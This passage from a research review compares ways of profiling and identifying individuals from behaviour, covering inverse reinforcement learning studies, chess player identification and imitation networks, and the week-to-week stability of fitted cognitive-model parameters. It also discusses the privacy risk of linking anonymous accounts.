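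The behaviour profile described the blue soldiers' situations with six measures, such as the distance to the nearest living enemy. The reward profile came from applying a version of Abbeel and Ng's method to that description. A classifier tested on each match in turn, after training on the others, identified the strategy correctly 72 per cent of the time with rewards and 61 per cent with behaviour. Always guessing the most common strategy would be right 36 per cent of the time. There were so few matches that the gap between the two profiles is only four correct answers, 26 against 22, which could easily be luck. The behaviour profile was better at recognising flanking.

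The clustering results are more informative. An algorithm given only the rewards sorted the matches into three groups. One contained only fallback matches (nine of the 11), another contained only assault and flanking matches (20 of the 25), and the third was a mix of the remaining seven. In all seven, the forces had started very close together. Soldiers often died before they could carry out any strategy, so the records may not have contained enough evidence. Clustering the behaviour profiles showed relatively little pattern.

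Rucker and colleagues calculated the rewards from the behaviour summaries, so any real advantage over the summaries must come from what the algorithm adds. It searches for rewards that would lead a simulated soldier into situations like those in the record, given how everyone else moved in that match. This may correct for some differences between matches, such as the starting distance, but only crudely, because the other soldiers follow their recorded paths and do not react to the simulated one. The researchers also chose their method of estimating the behaviour summary partly because it seemed to give the best rewards, which may have favoured the reward profiles.

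### Online shoppers

The studies so far used artificial agents, but Hayes, Bao and colleagues (2011), in *Use of Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identity Prediction*, tried to predict facts about real people from their browsing. Each participant shopped on Walmart's website four times, with five minutes and a $100 budget to buy a gift for a person described in a short profile. The researchers sorted the site's pages into ten types, such as department pages, lists of items and the checkout, and fitted a weight for each type.

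In their reward function, a shopper who has already seen n pages of some type gets

w × (M − (n + 1))

for viewing another, where w is the weight for that type and M is the greatest number of such pages anyone would want to see. Each visit is therefore worth less than the last, and the shopper eventually moves on to other pages. The weights had to be multiples of 0.05 that add up to 1, which allows about ten million combinations. The researchers searched for the combinations that best reproduced each browsing session, and picked a typical one when several did equally well.

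They identified gender correctly from these weights 67.6 per cent of the time and field of study (arts and sciences, engineering or commerce) 66.2 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to judge because the paper reports neither the number of participants nor how many belonged to each group. If two thirds of the participants were men, always guessing "man" would do about as well for gender. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.745 for gender, which is better evidence of a real difference because it does not depend on the share of men. But the scoring method used dozens of estimated values, and the paper describes no separate test data for it. With a small sample, much of the AUC could come from fitting noise. Hayes and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say they had no theory predicting that men and women would shop differently.

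The study also does not compare the fitted weights with counts. Hayes and colleagues argue that page frequencies lose the order in which people viewed the pages, and that people choose the next page in response to the current one. But their reward function does not depend on the current page. The total reward for a session depends only on how many pages of each type the shopper viewed, and order matters only in the measure used to compare a real session with a simulated one. Comparing the weights with counts of the ten page types would have been an obvious and easy way to test whether the weights added anything.

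### Accounts in an influence operation

Schneider and colleagues included a proper table of counts in their study of Reddit accounts linked to a Russian influence operation. Reddit had named 944 such accounts, but the study covered only 99, because most had no visible activity when the researchers collected the data and others had fewer than ten interactions.

The model sorts a user's situation into one of 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagrees. The user can take six actions: starting a thread, commenting on the post that opened a thread, waiting for a reply, and replying to a comment with agreement, neutrality or disagreement. A user's profile is a table of 72 probabilities, one for each action in each state. The researchers estimated this table in three ways.

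- **Frequencies:** the share of each action in each state, straight from the record.
- **Adversarial imitation:** one neural network learns to act like the user, while another tries to tell its actions from the real ones. Training continues until the imitations are hard to detect.
- **IRL:** a neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the researchers then calculate how an agent with those rewards would act.

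In the IRL version, therefore, the classifier received action probabilities rather than the rewards themselves. The experiment tests whether inferring a reward function first gives a better estimate of someone's policy than counting does, not whether rewards make good profiles on their own.

In each of 25 runs, the researchers matched the 99 linked accounts with about 99 ordinary ones that had records of similar length, and trained a classifier to separate them. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the text of the posts. The table gives the median macro-F1 in per cent. For the last two rows, they replaced some of the actions with random ones.

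| Record | Frequencies | Adversarial imitation | IRL | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 actions | 91.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.2 |
| First 50 actions | 94.4 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| Full record | 93.9 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| 10% of actions random | 93.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 | – |
| 40% of actions random | 90.9 | 88.4 | 87.9 | – |

On full records, the three behavioural methods are almost tied. With 198 accounts in a run, one percentage point is about two accounts. In more detailed results for ten actions, frequencies averaged 89.5, imitation 90.2 and IRL 89.6. All three averages are lower than the median for frequencies with only three actions, so even a two-point gap between methods may not mean much.

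Frequencies were also at a disadvantage because they have no settings to adjust. The researchers tried 162 combinations of settings for IRL, and macro-F1 ranged from 83.3 to 94.2 with the same type of classifier. For imitation, they tried 36, and scores ranged from 90.1 to 95.6. They used these scores to help choose the settings, and because there were only 99 linked accounts, the tuning and the final test apparently relied on the same ones. Tuning could easily produce a lead as small as imitation's one point on full records.

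In one group of IRL settings, macro-F1 rose from 89.3 to 93.2 when the researchers trained the reward network three times as long. Longer training generally brings the fitted policy closer to the user's actual frequencies, so the rough fit seems to have smoothed away details that helped identify the accounts. The close fit did about as well as counting.

Counting works here because the linked accounts behaved so differently from ordinary users. For half of them, the probability of starting a thread was about 85 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for ordinary users. Another 31 mostly commented on opening posts, and only 18 had a mix of actions resembling an ordinary user's. The difference appears at once, because linked accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while newcomers usually begin by replying to others. An even simpler profile, which ignored the states and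 tallied three kinds of post and the rough gaps between them, scored 89.8 after ten actions.

This also means the test was easy. The linked accounts belonged to a single campaign, and some of their similarity probably came from shared instructions. Reddit labelled them using its own detection methods, which may have missed accounts that behaved more like ordinary users. The ordinary users came from a dataset built around 15 communities concerned with news, politics, human rights and sexual identity. The linked accounts were also active in communities for jokes, cryptocurrency and general questions, where people may start threads more often. Part of the difference in behaviour could therefore come from where the accounts posted.

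### When fitted weights help

Qiao and Beling conclude that inferred rewards have the greatest advantage when there are many states and the records are short. Their grid has 100 squares and five actions, so the table has 500 entries, but 16 trajectories supply only 96 decisions. Most squares will have no data. If an agent's first few moves suggest that it values the border, a planning model can predict what the agent would do in the squares it never reached. The Reddit table has 72 entries, and every user starts in one of just five states, so even very short records can usually be compared directly.

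Ana and Ben show what a fitted reward can add when two records share no states. At their usual junction, the back road takes six minutes longer than the motorway and saves 0.6 litres. Suppose they both move to a new office and face another junction, where the more economical road takes four minutes longer and saves 0.5 litres. Ana's weights are −1 per minute and −5 per litre, and Ben's are −1 and −15. If they choose by the softmax rule with β = 1, they take the more economical road this often:

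| | Usual junction | New junction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 18% |
| Ben | 95% | 97% |

An unlabelled log from the new office shares no junctions with the old logs, so a table of counts cannot be used to identify the driver. But an observer who assumes that both drivers give a minute a weight of −1 can calculate their fuel weights from the old logs and predict the second column. If the driver in the unlabelled log took the economical road on almost every trip, it is probably Ben.

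*Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (2015) similarly argues that IRL is more informative and robust than summary statistics in financial markets, because it estimates what traders value under different market conditions.

However, the prediction can be wrong if the model misidentifies the reason for a driver's choices. If Ben avoids the motorway because of the lorries, and neither road at the new junction has any, he may take the faster one. The observer will then attribute his log to Ana. An observer using counts would do better here, by reaching no conclusion instead of a wrong one.

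Fitting a reward also spreads the effect of each recorded action to other states. This helps when the action reflects the agent's preferences, but hurts when it is a mistake or an error in the log. A wrong entry in one state changes only that state's frequencies, which may be why random actions hurt IRL more than frequencies on Reddit.

The size of the state space may not fully explain the conflicting results. Only Schneider and colleagues compared IRL with action shares in each state, and theirs was the only study in which IRL showed no advantage. Qiao and Beling's summaries left out much of the record, so a better table of counts might have narrowed IRL's lead on the grid as well. The grid, combat and shopping studies also share an author, Peter Beling, so they are not fully independent evidence for inferred rewards.

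All of these experiments sorted agents into a few groups. None used fitted weights to pick one person out of many, which is harder because two people in the same group may differ only slightly. Hayes and colleagues recorded four sessions per shopper but judged that they would need more data to test whether a person's weights stayed the same between sessions.

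## Learning style vectors from many players' games

Picking one person out of thousands takes far more data than those experiments had. Lichess, a free chess site, provides enough by publishing its users' games, and some users have played more than 10,000. With this much data, researchers don't need to choose features or assume a reward function. They can train a neural network on many people's moves and use whatever differences it learns.

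### One model for each player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a typical human of a given rating will make. For each of 400 players with at least 20,000 games, they trained a separate copy of Maia further on that player's games. On average, the personal copies predicted 4 to 5 per cent more of their players' moves than the standard Maia closest to each player's rating.

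To find out who had played a set of games, the researchers ran all 400 copies on it and chose the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98 per cent of the time from 100 games and 86 per cent from ten, although the models had not been trained to identify players. When the researchers left out roughly the first 15 moves of each game, accuracy fell to 55 per cent from 100 games and 11 per cent from ten.

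A small advantage in prediction is enough because it adds up. Suppose 100 games contain 4,000 moves by the unknown player, the right model predicts 55 per cent of them, and every other model predicts 50 per cent. The right model then gets about 2,200 moves right and each rival about 2,000. If the predictions are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is about 45 moves, so even with 399 rivals the right model would lose less than once in 500 attempts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove a more cautious guarantee. If the rivals are right with probability p (at least 0.5) and the correct model with probability p(1 + ε), the correct model wins with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves exceeds

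(24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)],

where n is the number of candidates. For these 400 players and 90 per cent certainty, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, so a tenfold larger pool needs about 5,500 more.

The researchers repeated the test using only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent, but that is only two or three more players out of 400, so the increase could be luck. Still, blunders alone worked as well as all the moves together, though only about 35 per cent of moves were blunders. By contrast, a simple classifier that used only how much each move worsened the position never identified more than 1.4 per cent of players. Players seem to differ much more in which mistakes they make than in how bad those mistakes are. This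 test apparently included the openings, so some of the blunders were probably opening errors that players repeat from habit.

The method needs a lot of data and computation. Training a model on one player's games helped only for players with at least 5,000 games. With 1,000 games, it made the predictions worse, lowering accuracy from 52.7 to 49.7 per cent. Each new candidate also needs a separate model, and the method must run each query through every model.

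### One network for all players

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a single two-stage network to produce the 512-number game vectors that they average into a player's profile.

1. Each of the player's moves enters as two chessboards, one before the move and one after. The network turns this pair into 320 numbers.
2. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, combines the moves of one game into the game's vector.

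The training method comes from speaker verification. Each training step uses 20 games from each of 40 players. Let y be the vector of one game by player j, and cₖ the average vector of player k's games in that batch. The network first calculates a scaled similarity between the game and each player,

Sₖ = w cos(y, cₖ) + b,

where w and b are numbers learned in training. The loss for the game is

L(y) = −Sⱼ + ln Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

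This loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability that the game belongs to its real player. Training reduces it by moving the game's vector towards those of the player's other games and away from those of everyone else's, which is why such losses are called contrastive. The constant b cancels out because it raises every similarity equally. The researchers leave the game out of its real player's average so that the network doesn't compare the game partly with itself.

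Suppose a batch has three players and w is 10. One of Ana's games has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to her other games, 0.6 to Ben's and 0.1 to Carla's. The probability that the game is Ana's is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If training raises the similarity to Ana's games to 0.9 and lowers the similarity to Ben's to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007.

The loss does not define style. Learning any pattern that recurs in one player's games and is less common in other players' games will reduce the loss, whether it is a way of attacking or a memorised sequence of moves.

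The researchers trained the network on games by 16,181 amateurs. It could identify new players without further training, and recognised them as well as the players it had trained on (86.0 per cent accuracy for new players and 85.3 per cent for those seen in training, with opening moves excluded). Accuracy levelled off once the reference and query sets each contained around 50 games.

### How much the openings reveal

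For comparison, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a much simpler profile. They counted which squares each piece moved from and to in the first five moves of each record, then averaged these counts over the player's games. The results below, in per cent, are for 100 reference games and 100 query games per player.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves used | Five-move counts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
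| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | All | 92.9 | 97.9 |
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | From move 15 | 24.4 | 86.0 |
| 9,465 amateurs | 9,465 | From move 15 | 17.1 | 73.7 |
| 41,184 amateurs | 41,184 | From move 15 | 8.5 | 54.0 |
| 408 top players | 2,157 | All | 65.1 | 55.4 |
| 408 top players | 2,157 | From move 15 | 3.9 | 30.8 |

With complete games, five opening moves identify amateurs almost as well as the network does, so the network's 97.9 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that it captures how people make decisions. Its 86.0 per cent accuracy from move 15 onward is better evidence, because by then most players are in positions they have not memorised and the simple counts do badly.

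However, discarding the first moves doesn't remove the influence of the opening. The researchers trained another network only on moves from move 15 onwards, and it identified 39 per cent of players in a pool of 232, while the main network identified 99 per cent on the same task. When they plotted the main network's vectors for top players, calculated from move 15 onwards, players with the same favourite first move tended to be close together. An opening affects where the pawns and pieces stand for much of the game, so a network trained on complete games can probably infer the opening from a later position. Similarly, if we deleted the first five turns from Ben's driving log, the rest would still show that he was on the back road.

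A stricter test would compare players in matched positions, as Wang and colleagues did with stretches of driving. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 86 per cent comes from players' openings and how much from how they handle unfamiliar positions.

Differences in skill seem to matter less. The network was 96.8 per cent accurate among 340 players rated between 1700 and 1799, and 95.3 per cent accurate among 400 players with mixed ratings. The mixed pool is a fairer comparison than the main test, which used more players. If the network relied heavily on skill, its accuracy should be clearly lower among the similarly rated players.

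Top players were much harder to identify, and on complete games the counts did better than the network. The network had trained only on amateurs, so it had probably learned little about how to distinguish openings that amateurs rarely play. Training a separate network on 1,813 top players didn't help. That network identified only 10.6 per cent of new top players from move 15, presumably because it had too few people to learn from.

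### Mixing shared adapters

The contrastive network can identify a player but cannot predict the next move. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does both. One large network predicts moves for everyone, and a separate short list of numbers for each player adjusts its predictions to that player.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W₀. An adapter is a correction to that matrix, formed by multiplying two much thinner matrices, so it contains relatively few numbers to learn. The chess version has 32 adapters at each adapted layer, shared by all players. In simplified form, the output h of such a layer for player p is

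h = (W₀ + AₚBₚᵀ) x, where Aₚ = Σᵢ αᵢAᵢ and Bₚ = Σᵢ αᵢBᵢ.

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the thin matrices of adapter i, and αᵢ is the share of that adapter in the player's mixture. The shares are the softmax of the player's style vector z, a list of numbers learned for that player, so they are positive and add up to 1. In the full version, the researchers divide each adapter into eight slices and mix each slice separately, so a chess player's style vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers.

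They first trained the large network on 244 million games by 47,864 players, then froze it and trained the adapters and the players' style vectors together. Adding a new player takes three steps.

1. Freeze the adapters as well as the large network.
2. Give the new player a style vector with random values.
3. Adjust only this vector, so that the network predicts the player's moves in 100 reference games as well as possible.

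To identify an unknown player, the researchers fit a new vector to the query games in the same way and find the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity. Training took 12 to 13 seconds of computing per player, compared with about 20 minutes for a separate model. The predictions were almost as good as those of the separate models, within one percentage point over a wide range of record lengths.

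Omi and colleagues identified 94.4 per cent of 10,000 players from a pool of 47,864. They used complete games, and the earlier results they compare theirs with also include openings, so the appropriate comparison is with the contrastive network's 97.9 per cent among 2,844 players. The network's 54.0 per cent among 41,184 players excludes the openings. The adapters lost only a few points in a pool 17 times as large, which is impressive, but there is no result for the contrastive network with openings in a pool that size. The adapters also had the advantage of more games per player, since the stored vectors came from most of each player's games, typically a few thousand, while the contrastive network had 100 reference games per player.

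Adapters trained on only 400 players identified new players with 87.6 per cent accuracy in a pool of 10,000, using 100 reference games for each. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' network, trained on the same 400 players, identified 79.1 per cent of new players in a pool of 2,844. Both tests included opening moves. Adapters therefore seem to need fewer training players than the network, although the two were tested on different players.

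The method also worked on Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. The researchers identified 86.7 per cent of 1,000 players in a pool of 2,000, using 100 five-minute matches from each. Differences in controllers or settings might help to identify a player. The researchers removed some of these differences by converting all recordings to the same sampling rate and reducing steering to three values, but did not test whether others remained.

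### Blending, steering and reading styles

A style vector controls a network that can play, so Omi and colleagues could change the vector and observe the effect. They first fitted one vector to the combined games of two players. In both chess and Rocket League, this vector was close to the average of the two players' own vectors, so averaging vectors roughly reproduces the style learned from combined games.

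Next they blended the style vectors of weaker chess players with those of stronger ones. If u is the weaker player's vector and v the stronger player's, the blend is (1 − λ)u + λv, where λ runs from 0 to 1. They did this for 100 pairs and had each blend play 1,000 games against the stronger player's model. The blend's share of wins rose fairly steadily with λ, reaching about half at λ = 1, where the two vectors are identical. A style vector evidently contains skill as well as style.

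To make the vectors easier to interpret, the researchers used hand-written functions from the chess engine Stockfish that score aspects of a position, such as danger to the king or how well a player is using a pair of bishops. They gave each player's model the same set of positions and measured how its chosen moves changed each score. Using a shared set matters because a player's real games contain more of some positions than others.

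They then used these scores to steer a player's style. The direction for a trait is the average vector of players who score high on it, minus the average vector of all players. Suppose vectors had only two entries, the average player's was (0.5, 0.5), and players with a high king-danger score averaged (0.7, 0.4). The direction would be (0.2, −0.1), and adding it to a player at (0.3, 0.6) would give (0.5, 0.5). Adding each direction to the vectors of 2,000 players increased the chosen trait, with modest effects on the others.

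This lets us learn how changing a vector affects play, but the individual entries are still unlabeled, and the engine's functions cover only traits that someone has coded. The scores also measure the model's moves, so they describe the player only if the model imitates that player well.

### Style weights and reward weights

The shares in a player's mixture, like fitted reward weights, are a short list of numbers that help to predict actions, but only reward weights describe goals. Ana's weights mean that a litre of petrol is worth five minutes to her. A share of 0.3 for adapter 17 only sets how much of that correction to add to the network.

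Most chess players have the same goal, to win, so a reward for winning cannot explain why two players of equal strength choose different moves. The differences must come partly from what they have memorised, what they tend to overlook and which kinds of position they enjoy. A softmax model with a reward for winning would treat blunders as random slips and predict the same slips for two equally consistent players. But players have been identified from their blunders, which suggests that their mistakes are characteristic rather than random.

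Adapters can reproduce these mistakes because they change the policy directly, but they do not separate mistakes from preferences. If Carla's model avoids exchanging queens, she may enjoy complicated positions or play simple endgames badly, and her style vector could be the same in either case.

The difference would also matter if the incentives changed, for example if a tournament stopped awarding points for draws. An observer with a reward function and a planning method could recalculate which moves were worth playing. A style vector contains no value for a draw, so the model would keep playing for draws until someone trained it on games under the new rule.

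### Learning a player from a few games

Most people have not played thousands of games, so *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models a new player by starting from similar players. The researchers train a move-predicting network on a varied set of people with long records, called prototypes, each with a personal vector. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and averages their vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. The researchers then adjust only this averaged vector to fit the new player's games.

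With about 20 games, this method raised the accuracy of move prediction from 51.5 to 53.2 per cent. Accuracy was only 51.9 per cent when the vector was fitted without first training on prototypes, and 52.5 per cent with that training but a starting vector based on rating alone. With about 500 games, the full method reached only 53.7 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore comes from other players' games, as in partial pooling.

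The network that finds similar prototypes can also identify players. From about 20 games, excluding each side's first five moves, it picked the right person from 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time. The candidates were the prototypes themselves, and the network had trained on their other games to tell them apart, so the result doesn't show that it could recognise someone it hadn't trained on from 20 games.

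*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tried to separate style from strength. A frozen network first predicts moves from the position and both players' ratings, and then a vector of 32 numbers for each player adjusts the predictions. Since the frozen network takes rating into account, the vector should contain less information about it. Carlson tested this by trying to predict players' ratings from their vectors. The vectors explained only 12 per cent of the variation in rating among club players and 16 per cent among strong players.

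A vector learned from ten of a new player's decisions made predictions worse. With about 60 decisions (roughly two games) it neither helped nor hurt, and predictions continued to improve up to 500. When Carlson started from the average vector of players with similar ratings, predictions were better from the beginning, so the method needed less data. But the vectors then mixed style with strength, explaining 48 per cent of the variation in rating.

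The benefit of a personal vector was also uneven. Carlson measured it by how much the vector raised the probability the system assigned to the move the person actually played. Among strong players, the improvement came mostly in the first few moves and disappeared when they had less than ten seconds left. It was larger among club players, and largest for the weakest of them. The vector rarely changed the system's top-ranked move, so for strong players it mostly shifted probability among moves that were already reasonable.

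### Judging an imitation

Predicting individual moves is an imperfect test of imitation, because the same person may choose different moves in the same position. A model that always plays someone's most common move would score well but lack that person's variety. Researchers have therefore recently looked for other tests.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained ten small language models, each on the games of a different grandmaster. Nine of the ten assigned higher probability to unseen games by the grandmaster they were trained on than to those by any of the others. This advantage was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame, so the researchers conclude that it cannot come just from memorised openings. That is reasonable for exact sequences of moves, but the opening also affects which positions arise later, as in the amateur games.

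In a survey of expert players at universities, 92 per cent agreed that playing style exists. But when the experts chose the main style of each of ten grandmasters from categories such as attacking and positional, they agreed strongly on only four. Lists of engine scores may be more useful than these categories for describing how players differ.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, judged models by the overall distribution of play instead of by exact move matches. They compressed each move, with the board before and after it, to a point on a 15 by 15 grid. They measured the distance between a player and the player's model by comparing how often their moves fell in each cell, with zero meaning identical distributions. For 16 leading players of the twentieth century, fitting personal vectors reduced the average distance from 0.159 to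 0.141. Making the model search ahead before each move reduced it to 0.101, although the share of moves the model predicted correctly fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent.

The researchers see this as promising evidence that the search improved the imitation, but they warn that the search may only have spread the moves more evenly over the grid. On average, the best imitation was no closer to its player than the two most similar players were to each other, at a distance of 0.101. Two sets of games by the same player were never more than 0.069 apart. The paper does not check whether each model is closer to its own player than to the other 15.

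In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whether models of people interact the way those people do. Hanna modelled eight elite players, using only their games against opponents outside the group, and then had the models play each other. For each of the 28 pairs, Hanna compared 10,000 simulated games with the two players' real games against each other, which totalled 1,609 across all pairs.

One method of personalising the models reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions of openings from 0.555 to 0.437, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment gave the best match. But this method did not improve the match in results (wins, draws and losses). Another method reduced the distance for results from 0.164 to 0.150 but had only a small effect on openings. Some of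 the remaining distance comes from having so few real games, since even a perfect model of the openings would typically score about 0.32 with samples this small.

Like the identification results, these tests suggest that a player's opening choices are very distinctive and relatively easy to learn, while the rest of their play is harder to reproduce and measure.

### Linking anonymous accounts

Some chess players keep a second account to try out new ideas without future opponents noticing. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that their method could link such an account to its owner and reveal when that person is online. A hundred games is not many for an active player, and anyone can download the records. The researchers worry more about similar methods outside chess, because marginalised people often benefit most from anonymity.

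The published accuracies do not directly show how well this would work, because all the tests used closed sets of candidates. Someone investigating an anonymous account can't be sure that its owner has another account, and Lichess has about 11 million players. The closest match could easily be someone else, so an investigator would want other evidence too, such as the times when both accounts are active.

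Changing openings makes recognition harder. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White by whether they first moved the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. The average vectors of the two groups were as far apart as the vectors of different players, with a cosine distance of 0.27. If a player used only one of these first moves on a secret account and only the other on their main account, perhaps half the candidates would be closer to the secret account than the main account is, so a search for the nearest vector would usually fail.

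This is encouraging for someone who wants to stay anonymous, but the researchers only measured average distances and did not try to identify people who had changed their openings to disguise themselves. The comparison also covers only games with White, and a player would need different replies with Black as well. An investigator could adapt by using training batches that compare each player's king's-pawn games with the same player's queen's-pawn games. The contrastive loss would then favour features that persist when the opening changes, which might include characteristic blunders. Learning a second set of openings also takes time, and a player may get worse results with it.

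Models that can play create other risks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note in their paper on separate models for each player that somebody could practise against a model of an opponent before a real game. A cheat might also use a personal model to avoid detection, since its moves resemble a human's more than an engine's do. The adapter method needs only 100 games and 256 numbers to imitate a new player. Because of such concerns, McIlroy-Young and colleagues published part of their stylometry code but said the trained model and the full training code might not be publicly available.

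## Whether a person's profile stays the same over time

Comparing a new chess account with an old one assumes that the player hasn't changed much in between. A profile can be used to identify someone later only if each person's profile varies less over time than profiles vary between people. Chess vectors meet this condition across different sets of a player's games, but psychologists have studied stability over time more directly, by giving people the same tasks weeks apart and fitting a model to each session.

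They usually measure stability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose each person has a long-run average for some number in the profile, such as a learning rate. If σ²_between is the variance of these averages across people, and σ²_within is the variance of one person's results around that person's own average, then

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if each person gets the same result every time. It is close to 0 if people's averages hardly differ compared with how much each person's results fluctuate. It is 0.5 if the variance between people equals the variance within each person.

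With an ICC of 0.5, comparisons based on a single session are often wrong. Suppose people's averages have a standard deviation of 2, and so does the noise in each session. If Ben's average is 2 higher than Ana's, the difference between their results in a single session has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.83, so Ana scores higher than Ben about 24 per cent of the time. Identifying people is even harder. If everything follows a normal distribution, matching a new result to the closer of two people's old results is right only 62 per cent of the time when the ICC is 0.5, and 81 per cent when it is 0.9. Combining measures improves accuracy, and with 19 independent numbers, each with an ICC of 0.5, the match would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

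### Seven tasks for twelve weeks

Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, gave people seven online tasks every week for 12 weeks. Of 141 recruits, 90 completed enough sessions to be included. The researchers fitted an established model of behaviour to each task, which gave 19 numbers per person per week. The table lists the ICC of each.

| Task | Fitted numbers and their ICCs |
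|---|---|
| Choose between a safer and a riskier lottery ticket | Risk attitude 0.95, consistency 0.90 |
| Choose between less money now and more money later | Time discounting 0.93, consistency 0.91 |
| Spot a change in a set of coloured squares | Detection threshold 0.96, noise 0.96 |
| Judge which of two piles has more coins | Precision 0.81 |
| Judge which way a cloud of dots is moving | Speed of gathering evidence 0.73, time for seeing and responding 0.68, caution 0.56 |
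| Learn which of two slot machines pays more | Weight on expected payoff 0.49, two weights on uncertainty 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Learn when to press a key and when to hold back | Effect of rewards and punishments 0.99, learning rate 0.90, general bias towards pressing 0.66, effect of neutral outcomes 0.65, Pavlovian bias 0.48, random responses 0.45 |

The Pavlovian bias is a tendency to act when a reward is possible and to hold back when a loss is possible, even if that is the wrong response.

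The two economic preferences, risk attitude and time discounting, were very stable. The weights describing how people explore the slot machines were much less stable, and the key-pressing task produced both the most and the least stable numbers in the study. By comparison, people's accuracy and reaction times mostly had ICCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

The figure for risk attitude comes from only 47 people. Schurr and colleagues excluded 32 of the 90 participants for choosing the safer ticket more than 80 per cent of the time, and then anyone who had missed a session. The 32 cautious people may well have been stable too, but their nearly identical choices would be little help in telling them apart.

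Practice changed nearly all the numbers. People became more accurate at tasks with right answers, and their choices between sooner and later payments became more consistent. They also took more risks and became more willing to wait for money. If practice moves everyone by the same amount, people stay in the same order, but Ana's result in week 12 may be closest to Ben's in week 1. A program that matches records from different stages of practice therefore has to correct for the average change.

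Mood had a detectable effect on only three of the 19 numbers. When people felt better than usual, they chose less consistently between sooner and later payments, gave fewer random responses in the key-pressing task, and were less drawn to the uncertain slot machine. These effects were small, with mood contributing 6 to 14 per cent of the variation over time in these three numbers, by the researchers' measure. For most of the 19, neither practice nor mood explained much of the variation.

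### Why grouping sessions by person raises stability

The ICCs in the table are high partly because of how Schurr and colleagues fitted their models. They assumed that each person's weekly values vary around that person's average. This form of partial pooling pulls each week's estimate towards the person's own average as well as the group's, which makes the person's 12 estimates more alike.

The researchers also tried a version that treated every session as if it came from a different person. The ICC of every number fell, in most cases to below 0.5.

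A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the variance is 1 between people, 0.25 from real weekly change, and 0.75 from measurement noise. If we estimate each week separately, the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5. Only a quarter of the variance within a person comes from real change, so a grouped fit shrinks each week's distance from that person's average to a quarter of its size. This reduces the variance within people from 1 to 0.0625 and raises the ICC to 0.94. If we could observe the true weekly values, the ICC would be 1/1.25 = 0.8. The grouped fit's ICC is higher than this true value because the fit removes some of the real change along with the noise.

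Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, warn that estimates from a joint fit can look too reliable for this reason. They instead estimate the correlation between sessions as part of the model, which accounts for how uncertain each estimate is. In the example, the correlation being estimated would be 0.8.

Grouping sessions by person is reasonable for measuring how stable people are. In an identification test it would leak the answer, because the fit uses the owner of each session. If researchers fitted all 12 weeks together and then used week 12 as the query, the fit would already have pulled the query towards its owner's other 11 weeks. A fair test can group the reference sessions, whose owners are known, but has to fit the query without using its owner's name. The lower ICCs are therefore the better guide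 for a query of one session.

### Other retests

Mkrtchian and colleagues tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, and fitted models to each session separately. In a gambling task, people chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between sessions was 0.68 for loss aversion (how much more losses count than gains), 0.78 for risk aversion and 0.80 for consistency. In a learning task, people chose among four options whose chances of winning and losing kept changing. The ICCs were 0.45–0.63 for learning rates and sensitivity to wins and losses, but 0.01 for the rate of random choices. A joint model of both sessions gave higher correlations, 0.87–0.91 for gambling and 0.64–0.85 for learning, except that the correlation for the rate of random choices stayed near zero.

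The same study came close to an identification test by using each person's first profile to predict their choices two weeks later. For gambling, people's own profiles predicted their choices better than other people's profiles did, and better than a profile of the average person. For learning, their own profiles beat other people's but were not significantly better than the average profile. The average is the harder comparison because using a stranger's profile can be worse than using no profile. Unlike the gambling profiles, the learning profiles evidently contained little useful information about individuals.

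Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, found even less stability in learning over five weeks. They tested 69 people on a task with fixed odds and 47 on one in which the better option kept switching. With one of their better-fitting methods, the ICCs for learning from gains and from losses were both 0.22 in the fixed-odds task. In the switching task, they were about 0.01 for gains and 0.56 for losses. Short personality questionnaires given to the same people had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93.

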